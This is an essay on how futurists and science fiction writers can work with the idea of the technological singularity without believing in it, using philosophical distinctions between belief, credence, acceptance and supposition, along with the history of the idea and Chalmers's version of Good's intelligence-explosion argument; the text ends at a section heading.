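# How futurists and science fiction writers should treat the singularity: engagement without belief

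## What people mean by the singularity, and who has to deal with it

The technological singularity is a predicted break in human history, in which greater-than-human intelligence or runaway technical change would alter the world so fast and so far that nobody living beforehand could foresee what comes after. Mathematicians were discussing the idea in the 1950s, and science fiction writers took it up in the 1980s. By 2026 the business press was covering it too. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) gathered the views of six executives, researchers, futurists and philosophers. They included Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, who had announced that July that the world was already in the singularity.

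Whether Altman was right depends on what he meant, because "singularity" covers at least three separate claims. Futurists and science fiction writers had to form a view of those claims long before AI companies did. Futurists study possible futures, for a living or as scholars, and science fiction writers set stories in them.

### Where the idea came from

The earliest known use of the word in this sense is in *John von Neumann* (1958), the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's memorial article for his friend of twenty-five years. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people could no longer go on living as they had. Ulam's sentence does not mention thinking machines. It summarizes a conversation he does not date, though later writers often print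 it as von Neumann's own words.

Those came in with the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. He wrote only "who am I to guess" about the principles that later machines would use.

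Vernor Vinge, a novelist, mathematician and computer scientist at San Diego State University, gave the idea its present name. He used the name in a 1983 magazine piece and in his 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*, and set out the argument in March 1993 at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) named four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge thought that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. He also thought that Good had recognized that machine intelligence could run away but had not pursued the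 most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass readership with *The Singularity Is Near*, which came out in September 2005 and has sold 255,000 copies. In *celebrating*, a web page for the book's fifteenth anniversary, Kurzweil (2020) explained that he began modeling technology trends to time his own inventions, because he believes most inventors fail because the market is not ready when they finish. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as expecting an AI that can do everything any human can by 2029, and a billionfold increase in human intelligence by 2045, when people will have merged with their machines. He calls the second event the Singularity. Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, a Romanian news report, notes that his 2024 sequel keeps both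 dates, but it also quotes an interview in which the multiplier for 2045 is a million rather than a billion.

### Three readings of the word

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) complained that people were combining different ideas under the name "singularity." He separated three schools of thought and gave each a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim. He argued that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. He listed himself as an advocate of one school, so he was not neutral, but the division is useful whatever one thinks of that school.

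Yudkowsky called his own school the intelligence explosion, a term he took from I. J. Good. In this view, intelligence has always produced technology, and once technology can also raise intelligence, each can keep improving the other. Machines then improve machines, each generation faster than the last, until they far surpass people. He compared the strong form to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Researchers have since asked which parts of the economy the loop must include. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a loop that runs through AI software alone, one that also needs better chip technology, and one that needs chip production as well. The software loop has the shortest delays, because training a new model takes less time than building a factory.

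The unpredictability reading is Vinge's view that people before the singularity cannot foresee life after it. Vinge (2007) wrote in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* that later events are as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm". The usual argument for the strong form of this view is that you would have to be at least as clever as a superhuman mind to know what it would do. Yudkowsky illustrated this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, arguing that you must play at its level to know where it will move. But the example supports only a weaker claim, because a spectator who could not name Deep Blue's next move could still have bet sensibly on it to win the game.

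On the accelerating-change reading, technology as a whole improves exponentially, so change eventually outruns human understanding. Kurzweil (2001) bases this reading on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, in a paper of the same name. He treats technology as a continuation of evolution, in which each stage yields better methods for building the next, so progress speeds up. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, it also attracts more money and effort, which increases the rate of exponential growth itself. In his account, any single method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limits, but another then replaces it and overall progress continues.

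His main evidence was a plot of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. The trend continued through five successive technologies, from electromechanical devices to integrated circuits.

He then moved from computing to progress in general, whose pace he said doubles about every ten years, a figure Kurzweil (2005) repeated to a public audience in *Kurzweil's Law*. He concluded that the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the speed of 2001, the first hundred of them within 25 calendar years. Counting each decade at the speed it reaches only at its end gives these numbers: ten years at double speed, ten at four times and five at eight times make 100. If the speed rises smoothly instead, the same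 doubling gives about 67 years' worth in the first 25 and about 14,800 over the century. That correction is modest. A harder problem is that nobody has an agreed measure of progress as such, whereas an engineer can measure computing in calculations per second per dollar.

A person can hold any one of these readings without the others. Someone might expect an intelligence explosion, in which machines redesign themselves until they reach the limits of their hardware, and still think the outcome is partly foreseeable, because the machines will need energy and materials, so physics and economics will settle much of what they do. The future might also become unpredictable without an explosion. Biologists might produce a single person whose mind is as far above ours as ours is above a dog's, and nobody might ever repeat or improve on the result. Vinge doubted that a thousand years of dog thoughts,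 run at high speed, would add up to one human insight, and on that view the single mind might be enough to make the future unpredictable. The philosopher John Danaher, in *The Singularity* (2012), uses the name "AI+ thesis" for a similar position about machines, that AI will exceed human intelligence without setting off an intelligence explosion.

Kurzweil believes in accelerating change but not in unpredictability. He grants that some people think nobody can see past the singularity, but he argues that humans can think abstractly enough to make meaningful statements about life afterwards, and he makes many of them. Someone else could believe in unpredictability without acceleration. They might think that technology in general has stalled, but that one lucky laboratory result could produce a superhuman mind next year and make everything after it impossible to predict.

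If Vinge read him correctly, von Neumann had in mind something like accelerating change without an intelligence explosion. Humans keep inventing faster, and society ends up with what Vinge called "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Conversely, a person who sees little improvement in transport, housing or energy can still believe in an intelligence explosion, because Forethought's software loop does not depend on faster progress in any of them.

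Writers seldom keep to one meaning of the singularity. Vinge based his dates on the steady improvement of computer hardware, which is an argument from accelerating change. He also expected superhuman minds to create still cleverer ones, which is Good's intelligence explosion. Kurzweil's essay likewise includes a passage on a thousand enhanced scientists who make themselves more intelligent still. The strong forms of these ideas conflict. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who extends the current trend in computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe 2099. If Vinge is right, nobody can make that forecast, and if Good is right, the trend will have broken upwards long before then. Altman's announcement of July 2026 is closest to Kurzweil's view, because he described one continuous exponential with no decisive tipping point. A believer in a sudden explosion could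 have accepted everything he said about the curve and still denied that the singularity had arrived.

### Infinity, and whether anyone needs it

The word comes from mathematics. A function has a singularity where it breaks down, usually because its value grows towards infinity. Physicists use the term for the centre of a black hole, and Kurzweil mentions both senses. The black hole suits the unpredictability reading, because no outside observer can see past its event horizon. The mathematical sense has misled people about the other two readings.

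Exponential growth can produce enormous quantities, but it never reaches infinity at a finite date. If a quantity x grows at a rate proportional to its present level, so that dx/dt = rx, then x(t) = x₀e^(rt), where x₀ is the starting level. The quantity doubles at fixed intervals forever.

Growth proportional to the square of the present level behaves differently. Choose units so that dx/dt = x². Dividing by x² and integrating gives 1/x₀ − 1/x = t, and therefore

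x(t) = x₀/(1 − x₀t).

The denominator reaches zero when t = 1/x₀, and at that moment x has no finite value. If t is in years and x₀ is 0.02, growth starts at 2 per cent a year and the denominator reaches zero in year 50. The table compares this growth with an exponential that starts at the same rate, with both levels as multiples of the starting level.

| Year | Exponential growth | Growth with the square of the level |
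|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 37.5 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 43.75 | 2.4 | 8 |
| 49 | 2.7 | 50 |
| 49.9 | 2.7 | 500 |
| 50 | 2.7 | no finite value |
| 100 | 7.4 | −1 |

The first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5, the next 6.25, and infinitely many such doublings fit into 50 years. After that the formula gives negative values, which make no sense for a population or an economy. This means only that the actual population or economy must stop following the curve before the 50 years are up.

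In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation of this kind to 24 estimates of world population covering about two thousand years, and it gave an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026. Canal 26's *Heinz von Foerster, científico austríaco* (2026) explains that the date marked the limit of the model and that von Foerster never expected infinitely many people. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the equation was more accurate than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and population began to fall behind it around 1993. The growth rate had already peaked in 1970, according to Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*. They fitted population and economic output with a singularity at 2052, give or take ten years, and interpreted it as a sign of a change of regime that had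 already begun.

None of the three readings requires a finite-time singularity. Danaher defines the intelligence explosion as each machine building a better one "up to some limit of intelligence or resources", and a process that stops at a limit never reaches infinity. The unpredictability reading is about what people can know, so it would hold even if all growth stopped the day after a superhuman mind appeared. Kurzweil says that growth rates "remain finite" and that the change looks like a rupture from our present position.

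Kurzweil says that progress will double in fourteen years and again in seven more. In *Appendix L*, the historian Michael Bess takes this literally and thinks the reasoning soon becomes absurd. He is right if each interval is half the one before, because 14 + 7 + 3.5 and so on comes to 28 years, and no doubling can happen after that. But Kurzweil is not committed to the halving continuing forever. A growth rate that itself grows exponentially over time gives a finite value on every date. The intervals shrink more and more gradually, in the long run roughly in the proportions 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and those fractions add up without limit.

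Some economists and computer scientists build models in which a quantity becomes infinite in finite time. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) surveys several, including one by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who judged the assumptions behind his result too optimistic.

### Two trades that need a future

Futurists tell people who have to make decisions now what may happen. Their audience may be a company planning a factory, a ministry, an army or sometimes the reading public. Some futurists, of whom Kurzweil is the best known, predict when particular events will happen. Others practise what is called foresight, exploring several possible futures in order to improve a present decision. Their typical product is the scenario, a detailed account of one future that they present as possible rather than predicted. A port authority considering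 a sea wall needs to know whether the wall would be a serious mistake in any of four scenarios, but it does not need to know which one will come true. The futurist should give such a client an account that is relevant to the decision and candid about how much anybody knows.

A science fiction writer owes the reader a story. Readers can't fairly fault a novel about a Martian colony because nobody lives on Mars, but they can complain if the colony breaks the book's own rules or its people behave as no one in their position would. Writers of "hard" science fiction must also respect known science. Vinge described them as writers who try to write specific stories about what technology may do for us.

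Both trades therefore need a future that somebody can describe, and the singularity might make that impossible. Vinge reported in 1993 that novelists already felt a wall across the future, and he said in his 2007 talk that his definition makes long-term thinking impractical almost by itself. The other two readings are less drastic but still cause problems. If Good was right, a scenario for 2060 in which human officials make all the important decisions rests on a large unstated assumption. If Kurzweil is right, anyone who projects the next twenty years from the last twenty will underestimate how much will change.

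Vinge told the same audience that he still regarded the singularity as the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, but that a good science fiction writer or scenario planner should always consider alternatives. He worked out one, the "Age of Failed Dreams", in which large software projects fail more and more spectacularly, demand for faster chips dries up because nobody can use them, and hardware stops improving although no physical barrier prevents it. In the scenario's 2040, old nerds wander their retirement homes asking where the Singularity is. From there he sketched three longer histories: a return to nuclear confrontation, a golden age, and a cycle of collapse and recovery.

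He believed in the singularity but supposed, for an evening, that he was wrong. Many futurists and novelists, by contrast, doubt the singularity or have no settled opinion about it, yet clients and readers keep asking them about it. Some critics would tell them to ignore it, because its advocates behave like a religious congregation or because poverty, climate change and war deserve more attention. Can futurists and novelists work seriously with an idea they don't believe, and should they?

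## Believing a claim, giving it a probability, and supposing it for a purpose

People often work with claims they do not believe. An insurer prices the risk of a flood she does not expect, and a novelist may spend two years writing about a war that never happened. Philosophers have names for the attitudes involved, which differ in the evidence a person needs to adopt them and in what they commit her to do.

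### Belief and credence

Believing a claim means holding it to be true. In *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, the philosopher Laura Soter describes beliefs as the default background of thought. They guide a person's reasoning and plans without her having to consult them, and they change more or less automatically when she encounters new evidence. On this standard picture, she cannot choose her beliefs. If somebody offered a futurist a thousand pounds to believe that machines will surpass people by 2045, she could say she believed it, but the money would give her no reason to think it true.

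Belief therefore needs evidence, or at least something the believer takes for evidence. It also commits the believer to certain expectations and choices. Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* compares a belief to a character trait such as a hot temper, which a person has if she matches a pattern of dispositions. In his example, somebody who believes there is beer in the fridge will presumably look there when she wants one, and be surprised to find none. Similarly, somebody who believes that an intelligence explosion will come by 2040 should be surprised if 2041 arrives without one, and should hesitate before starting a career that pays off in 2050. On this account, people can also match only part of the pattern. A man who calls the explosion certain at conferences but pays into an ordinary pension is hard to classify, and there may be no further fact about whether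 he "really" believes in it.

Credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, from 0 to 1, whereas belief is yes or no. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* (2008) gives the example of Sophia, who believes that Vienna is the capital of Austria. Her degree of belief in that is also at least twice her degree of belief that it will be sunny there tomorrow. A person can have a credence on very little evidence, but she should revise it as evidence comes in. If she gives a claim 0.3, she must give its denial 0.7, and she should take risks in line with those numbers.

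A credence also needs a definite claim, so nobody can sensibly put a number on "the singularity" before saying which reading they mean and by what date. A futurist might give 0.6 to the accelerating-change reading and 0.1 to an intelligence explosion before 2060 without contradiction.

### Acceptance

To accept a claim is to use it as a premise for some purpose, without necessarily believing it. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described acceptance as a policy of "deeming, positing, or postulating" the claim. Soter gives the example of a lawyer who believes on the evidence that her client is guilty but accepts his innocence while she tries the case. She chose to accept his innocence, though she could not have chosen to believe it, and she can stop accepting it when she leaves the courtroom.

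A person needs a reason to accept a claim, but the reason can be practical, moral or professional, and the claim need not be likely. Having accepted it, they must think and act as if it were true wherever the purpose applies. A lawyer who accepts that her client is innocent, for example, has to find another explanation for his fingerprints.

Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept something in one context and not in another. For example, a builder who thinks a job will probably cost £40,000 may plan on £50,000, because running out of money with the roof off is much worse than having some left over. He doesn't believe the higher figure, but he isn't pretending, because he borrows that amount from the bank. Bratman distinguishes this kind of acceptance from mere supposition and pretence. A ministry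 could treat the intelligence explosion the same way, and draw up a hiring plan on the premise that machines will do most clerical work within ten years.

*Believing, Accepting, and Holding True* distinguishes accepting a claim from believing it, but argues that acceptance rests on belief and is a kind of belief. Even on this view, a futurist could accept the singularity without believing in it, because the underlying belief could be about something else, for instance that the premise will help the ministry find the weak points in its plan.

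The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen uses "acceptance" in a sense that is less helpful here. For him, accepting a scientific theory means believing everything it implies about observable things, including things nobody has yet observed, and committing oneself to working with it. A physicist can therefore accept a theory of electrons and stay agnostic about whether electrons exist. But an intelligence explosion would be observable in factories, bank balances and power stations, so anyone who accepted the prediction in van Fraassen's sense would have to believe it. Futurists who want to engage with the prediction without believing it need "acceptance" in the sense used by Cohen and Bratman.

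### Supposition, make-believe and pursuit

To suppose a claim is to assume it temporarily to see what would follow. Supposing requires no evidence, and it commits a person only to working out the consequences honestly until she drops the assumption.

Charles Stross, the British novelist who wrote *Accelerando*, gave an unusually explicit example in *Re: The non-existence of posthumans* (Stross, 2001), a message to a mailing list. He set out the argument for the singularity with the conditionals in capital letters: IF a computer can think as well as a human, and IF we build one, THEN that computer can build another, and more processing power will make it faster. He thought this led to very rapid improvement but not to a singularity, which required a further assumption he called "the big leap of faith", that there are higher kinds of intelligence which we could no more understand than the cat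 on his mouse mat could understand his message. He then listed the assumptions the argument depends on and described them as testable. He wrote that he did not know whether higher kinds of intelligence are possible and that there was no evidence.

A person can be confident of a conditional like this while doubting the "if". She might give an intelligence explosion a probability of 0.02, and still give the collapse of income-tax revenue a probability of 0.8 supposing that an explosion happens. Her credence that both will happen is 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016. Most of what a futurist knows about the singularity is conditional, and she can get a conditional wrong even if she is right about the odds of the event. Stross, for example, called it "certain" that the human-equivalent machine could build another. That is too strong, because a machine equal to one person has only one person's abilities, and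 no single person has ever built such a machine.

Readers of a novel engage in make-believe. The philosopher Kendall Walton, in *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990), starts with a game in which children agree that tree stumps count as bears. A stump hidden in a thicket is then a bear in the game, even if no child has found it. Similarly, a novel's text determines what its readers are to imagine. A reader therefore needs evidence about the text rather than the world, and she is committed to imagining what it prescribes while she reads. An author also has more freedom than someone who merely supposes a claim. If a futurist supposes an intelligence explosion and finds that it would need more electricity than the planet generates, she has to report the problem, whereas a novelist can invent a new kind of power station.

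Finally, a person may judge an idea worth working on. The philosopher Larry Laudan, in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), called this pursuit and separated it from acceptance. He argued that scientists can reasonably pursue a young approach that is solving problems faster than its rivals, even if an older one has a much stronger record. Pursuit requires signs of promise and commits a person to spend time or money. The probability someone gives an idea does not settle whether it is worth pursuing. A futurist may think the singularity likely but have nothing left to say about it, or think it unlikely but find that it keeps raising questions her clients have missed.

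### Vinge, Schroeder and Stross

Vernor Vinge predicted the singularity and also recommended planning for the possibility that he was wrong. The dates he gave in 1993 imply that he assigned it a high probability. In a 2007 talk he described it as the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, which is compatible with thinking it unlikely. Suppose a person gives catastrophe a probability of 0.5, the singularity 0.2, and each of three quieter futures 0.1. The singularity is then her most likely non-catastrophic outcome, even though she thinks the odds are four to one against it. Vinge gave no numbers in that talk, so his words do not settle whether he believed in 2007 that the singularity would come.

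Vinge had a good reason to plan for a future without the singularity, however likely he thought the singularity was. He told his audience that planning more than fifty years ahead could have great practical importance if the singularity did not happen. He thought such planning impractical otherwise, so on his view nearly all the value of a fifty-year plan lay in the futures where his prediction failed. Someone who gives the singularity a probability of 0.9 should therefore base the plan on the 0.1 chance that it does not happen.

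Vinge also took different attitudes to different versions of the claim. *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024) includes a March 2008 interview in which he discussed a "hard take-off", a singularity that is over in about a hundred hours. Most of his friends thought this terribly unlikely, but Vinge found it less implausible. He pointed out how fast early humans must have seemed to the animals they hunted, and recalled a computer worm that he thought had reached nearly every vulnerable machine in the world within about 20 minutes. But he added, "I'm not saying that's the way it's going to be." He was arguing only that a hard take-off is imaginable, which is reason enough to suppose one for a purpose but not nearly enough to believe it will happen.

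Karl Schroeder is a Canadian novelist who also works in foresight. He told io9 in *Karl Schroeder Talks About Futurism vs. Science Fiction* that he entered the field around 2005, when the Canadian army asked him to turn workshop papers into something a four-star general could understand, and he wrote them up as a story. He later took a master's degree in foresight. In *Karl Schroeder*, the notes to a podcast interview, Danaylov (2012) reports that Schroeder considered the singularity possible but not probable. This is the interviewer's paraphrase, and it fits any credence from just above zero to about a half. The notes also quote Schroeder's advice: "Sure, take the singularity – use it – it's a lens. Develop other lenses!"

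A lens is neither true nor false, so using one doesn't require belief, but it can still distort. Schroeder guards against this by using several. In *I am the very model of a Singularitarian*, published on Stross's weblog, Schroeder (2011) explained that he thought the singularity had become a whole way of thinking, which people should not simply affirm or deny. He offered a rival set of assumptions called the Rewilding, in which civilization advances by blurring the border between the artificial and the natural, and intelligence, however great, is not the main driver of change. He wrote that all of it could be wrong, and "it's not my job to determine that."

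Schroeder's position combines supposition with a judgment about what is worth pursuing. In the 2012 interview he called the singularity an old idea and no longer the most interesting one, so he was telling people to keep using it but to put their new effort elsewhere. His remark about his job suits a novelist better than a consultant. Foresight as he practises it is less about prediction than about "designing against surprise", and a client can't prepare for every surprise. Somebody has to judge which ones to spend money on, and that takes at least a rough estimate of how probable they are. Schroeder evidently had such an estimate for the singularity, because he told Danaylov that it was not probable.

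In *Three arguments against the singularity*, Stross (2011) complained of email from people who had read his novel *Accelerando* and assumed he was a zealot awaiting the singularity. He wrote that it was time to say what he really thought, so he explained his view, the short version of which was "Santa Claus doesn't exist." Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) presented the essay as a statement of his personal beliefs. The novelist Ramez Naam reports in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* that people naturally take him for a believer too, because he writes about uploaded brains and teaches at Singularity University.

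Stross's full disavowal is more careful than the line about Santa Claus. He said he could not prove that AI would not rapidly take over its own development, but guessed that the prospects were poor, which amounts to giving it a low probability. He ended by saying that he did not rule the ideas out, but thought it "unwise to live on the assumption" that they would arrive in his lifetime. That last remark is about acceptance. A person can decline to plan her life around an event without having a settled view on whether it will happen.

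Stross was still writing fiction about the singularity. Six months later, he told Locus in the interview *Charles Stross* (2011) that he was most of the way through *The Rapture of the Nerds*, a novel written with Cory Doctorow and set after the singularity. In the same interview, he listed AI among the stock devices of science fiction that are more or less plausible "but which may not actually ever exist". He could write the novel and doubt its premise without changing his mind.

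### Whether a high credence without belief is evasion

In *Stross on Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that Stross had made it clear that he did not want to be associated with singularity fans, but not that he disagreed with them much. Hanson thought most thoughtful fans would grant many of Stross's points, which left open when AI would arrive and how fast it would improve. A commenter on the post quoted Stross as saying that he was "not convinced that the singularity isn't going to happen" and was deathly tired of its cheerleaders. People who say they don't believe in the singularity may sometimes mean that they don't want to be associated with its fans.

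Philosophers can make the suspicion precise with the Lockean thesis. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, a person should believe a claim if and only if her degree of belief in it is above a certain threshold. Applied to a futurist with a high credence, the argument runs:

1. A person should believe a claim exactly when her credence in it is above some threshold, say 0.85.
2. This futurist's credence in an intelligence explosion before 2060 is 0.9.
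3. So she should believe that one is coming, and if she is rational she does believe it.
4. If she believes it and tells her clients that she doesn't, she is misleading them.

The usual reply to the first premise is the lottery paradox. In a fair lottery with ten tickets and one certain winner, each ticket has a 0.9 probability of losing, which is the futurist's number. By the Lockean thesis, I should believe of each ticket that it will lose. If I may also believe whatever follows from my beliefs taken together, I should believe that no ticket will win, even though I know that one will. Raising the threshold does not help, because a threshold of 0.999 fails in the same way with ten thousand tickets.

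A defender can keep the thesis by denying that a rational person always believes the conjunction of everything she believes. An author, for example, may believe each sentence in her book and still sensibly believe that there is a mistake in it somewhere. Other philosophers give up the threshold instead, and hold that a high statistical probability never by itself entitles anyone to believe a claim. But this second view may not help the futurist, because her 0.9 presumably comes from an argument about how machines will develop, not from counting tickets.

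So the paradox may excuse her from using the word "believe", but not from giving a probability. A ticket-holder who won't say he believes his ticket will lose can still be expected to tell a friend that it has a nine in ten chance of losing.

The other reply concerns the fourth premise. A professional's duties may require her to present something other than her private opinion, as a defence lawyer's do. Nobody calls the lawyer a liar for arguing that her client is innocent, because the judge and jury know that this is her job. A futurist who presents four scenarios without favouring any could claim the same protection if her client knows that the exercise leaves out her own opinion. Many clients don't know this, though, and will ask which scenario she expects. Her answer is then testimony, and if her credence in one of them is 0.9, she should say so.

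Whether "I don't believe it" is honest depends on what the listener will infer from it. It is true if the speaker gives the singularity a probability of 0.02. At 0.3 it is still true but can mislead, since most people will take it to mean "it won't happen". At 0.9 it would deceive almost everybody, whatever the right theory of belief is. The objection therefore succeeds against someone who hides a high credence, but not against someone who states it and then works on the other scenarios.

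### What the number changes

Suppose a regional government has two decisions to make and asks a futurist about an intelligence explosion before 2050. It could pay £1 million to keep enough trained staff and paper records to run its services by hand, which would save it £20 million if an explosion disrupted its systems. It could also spend £4 million on a training college that would return £10 million unless an explosion made the training worthless. If p is the credence in an explosion, the expected saving from the staff and records is £20p million, and the expected return from the college is £10(1 − p) million.

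| Credence | Expected saving from reserve (cost 1) | Expected return from college (cost 4) | Sensible decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.4 | 9.8 | No reserve, build the college |
| 0.3 | 6 | 7 | Keep a reserve, build the college |
| 0.9 | 18 | 1 | Keep a reserve, no college |

The reserve is worth its price if the probability of an explosion is above 0.05, and the college is worth its price unless that probability is above 0.6. Because the thresholds differ, the client learns more from the futurist's number than from a yes or no about her beliefs. At 0.3, the government should fund both the reserve, as insurance against an explosion, and the college, as an investment in a future without one. Each is worth its price at that probability, though funding both looks inconsistent to anyone who thinks people must either believe or disbelieve.

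At a probability of 0.02, the futurist would normally give most of her time to other things, but she might still include the scenario if the stakes were high enough. If the reserve saved £100 million instead of £20 million, its expected value would be £2 million, and it would still be worth buying. She should tell the client that she included the scenario because of its potential cost, not because she expects it to happen.

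Nielsen argues in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* that a reasonable probability for artificial intelligence lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and that 0.01 would require an insight into how human thought works that nobody yet has. A critic might therefore say that 0.02 for an explosion is too confident, but human-level AI is only one step towards an explosion. Somebody who gives human-level AI 0.2, a figure Nielsen can imagine a sceptic holding, and gives an explosion 0.1 if such AI arrives, ends up at 0.02 for the two together.

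A futurist who gives the singularity a probability of 0.9 risks misleading her audience if she presents it as one of four scenarios on slides of equal size, because that format suggests each has about one chance in four. She can keep the other three scenarios, and by Vinge's reasoning the fifty-year plan belongs in them, but she has to put her probability on the slide.

### Whether supposing a thing for long enough makes people believe it

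The opposite worry is that engagement without belief doesn't last. A futurist who spends ten years working out the consequences of an intelligence explosion may start to expect one, even if she has found no new evidence for it.

Soter gives a reason to think this could happen. On her account, acceptance takes continuous effort, because a person has to notice each time her real belief is about to guide her reasoning, stop it, and redirect her thoughts to what she has accepted. This is manageable for an afternoon, but a father who believes his child is lying about something serious, and decides to accept the child's word in general, has to do it all day for years. Soter suggests that such a person may find it easier to look for evidence that would let him believe. Even if he does not try to change his mind, his new habits change what he notices and which questions he asks, so he collects different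 evidence from someone who never accepted the claim and may end up with different beliefs.

Her psychological evidence comes from research on emotion. People who suppress the outward signs of a feeling find it tiring and do worse at other demanding tasks, and suppression does not directly stop the feeling from arising. She argues that people hold back the effects of a belief in the same way. The research supports her claim about effort by analogy, since it studied feelings, not beliefs. Her further point about changing beliefs is an argument, not an experimental result.

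Imagining an outcome can directly make it seem more likely. Before the American presidential election of 1976, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning. Those who had imagined a candidate's victory then rated it as more likely. Carroll's explanation was that people judge an event more probable when they can easily bring it to mind. If imagining an election result can do this, a novelist or futurist who has imagined an entire post-singularity world in detail has reason to distrust the probability she gives it. However, Carroll measured the effect of a short exercise, and years of professional work could strengthen that effect or could reveal so many difficulties that it disappears.

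Stross, by contrast, was telling readers by 2011 that the singularity was unlikely, after years of writing about it. He had read the roboticist Hans Moravec with excitement around 1990 and had taken part in online discussions among enthusiasts since the early 1990s. One case proves little, and irritation with his fans may have influenced him as much as his reflections on the subject. But his case shows that a person can work with a supposition for a long time without coming to believe it.

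There is also some evidence for a remedy. In 1995 the psychologists Edward Hirt and Keith Markman reported that people who explain how one outcome might come about grow more confident in it, and that this bias shrinks when they also explain a different outcome. Schroeder's advice to develop other lenses amounts to the same procedure. It protects the person who does the exercise, but not a reader who picks up only one of the stories. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Stross complaining in 2023 that rich men had read the cyberpunk novels of the 1980s and "mistook a dystopia for a road map", although the novelists were entertainers, not futurists.

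## The argument for taking the singularity seriously

A futurist who tells a client that an intelligence explosion has a probability of 0.02, or 0.3, should be able to explain where the number came from. Most attempts to justify such a number start from Good's 1965 argument that an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and he called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

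His argument supports only the intelligence explosion, not the accelerating-change or unpredictability readings.

### Good's argument in premises

The philosopher David Chalmers quotes Good's passage at the start of *The Singularity*, an article from 2010, and rebuilds it so that critics have to say which part they reject. By "AI" he means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

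1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, a much more cautious timeline than Kurzweil's or Vinge's. Chalmers also attaches the words "absent defeaters" to every line. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent beings, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. He keeps the definition narrow because, if a defeater were anything that prevents a singularity, the argument would show only that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it.

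The economist Robin Hanson objected that even this conclusion was too weak to matter, because human intelligence is rising anyway. IQ scores go up by about three points a decade, and culture develops too, so people might reach the AI++ level without machines. Chalmers answered in 2012, in a reply to 26 commentaries that is also called *The Singularity*. He argued that three points a decade comes to 90 points in 300 years, which would produce some extraordinary people but nothing like the gap between a human and a mouse. He also saw no reason to expect culture to close that gap within centuries.

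### Reaching the human level

Chalmers supports the first premise mainly by arguing that the brain is a machine, that we will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close enough simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. Philosophers have attacked each part of this argument. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, that humans are more sophisticated than any machine. Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce. Chalmers points out that the premise doesn't require an ordinary computer. If quantum processes make people intelligent, engineers could in principle build something that uses them.

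John Searle objects that a simulated brain might behave like a person without understanding anything. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone. That is the right measure for futurists, because a machine that designed new weapons or medicines would change the world their clients have to plan for, even if it had no inner life.

Chalmers offered a second argument: evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that intelligent life might need so much luck that it arises on only one planet in billions, and only beings on that planet could wonder about it. We can therefore infer little from our own existence about how hard it is to produce intelligence. Chalmers took this objection seriously enough to give the evolutionary argument a secondary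 role.

In 2010 he thought human-level AI more likely than not before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years. He admitted that every approach to AI had gone through a cycle of optimism and disappointment. Many critics of the singularity nevertheless accept that human-level AI is likely. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh predicted machines of superhuman intelligence within 30 or 40 years and denied only that there would be runaway growth in their intelligence.

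### From human level to slightly above it

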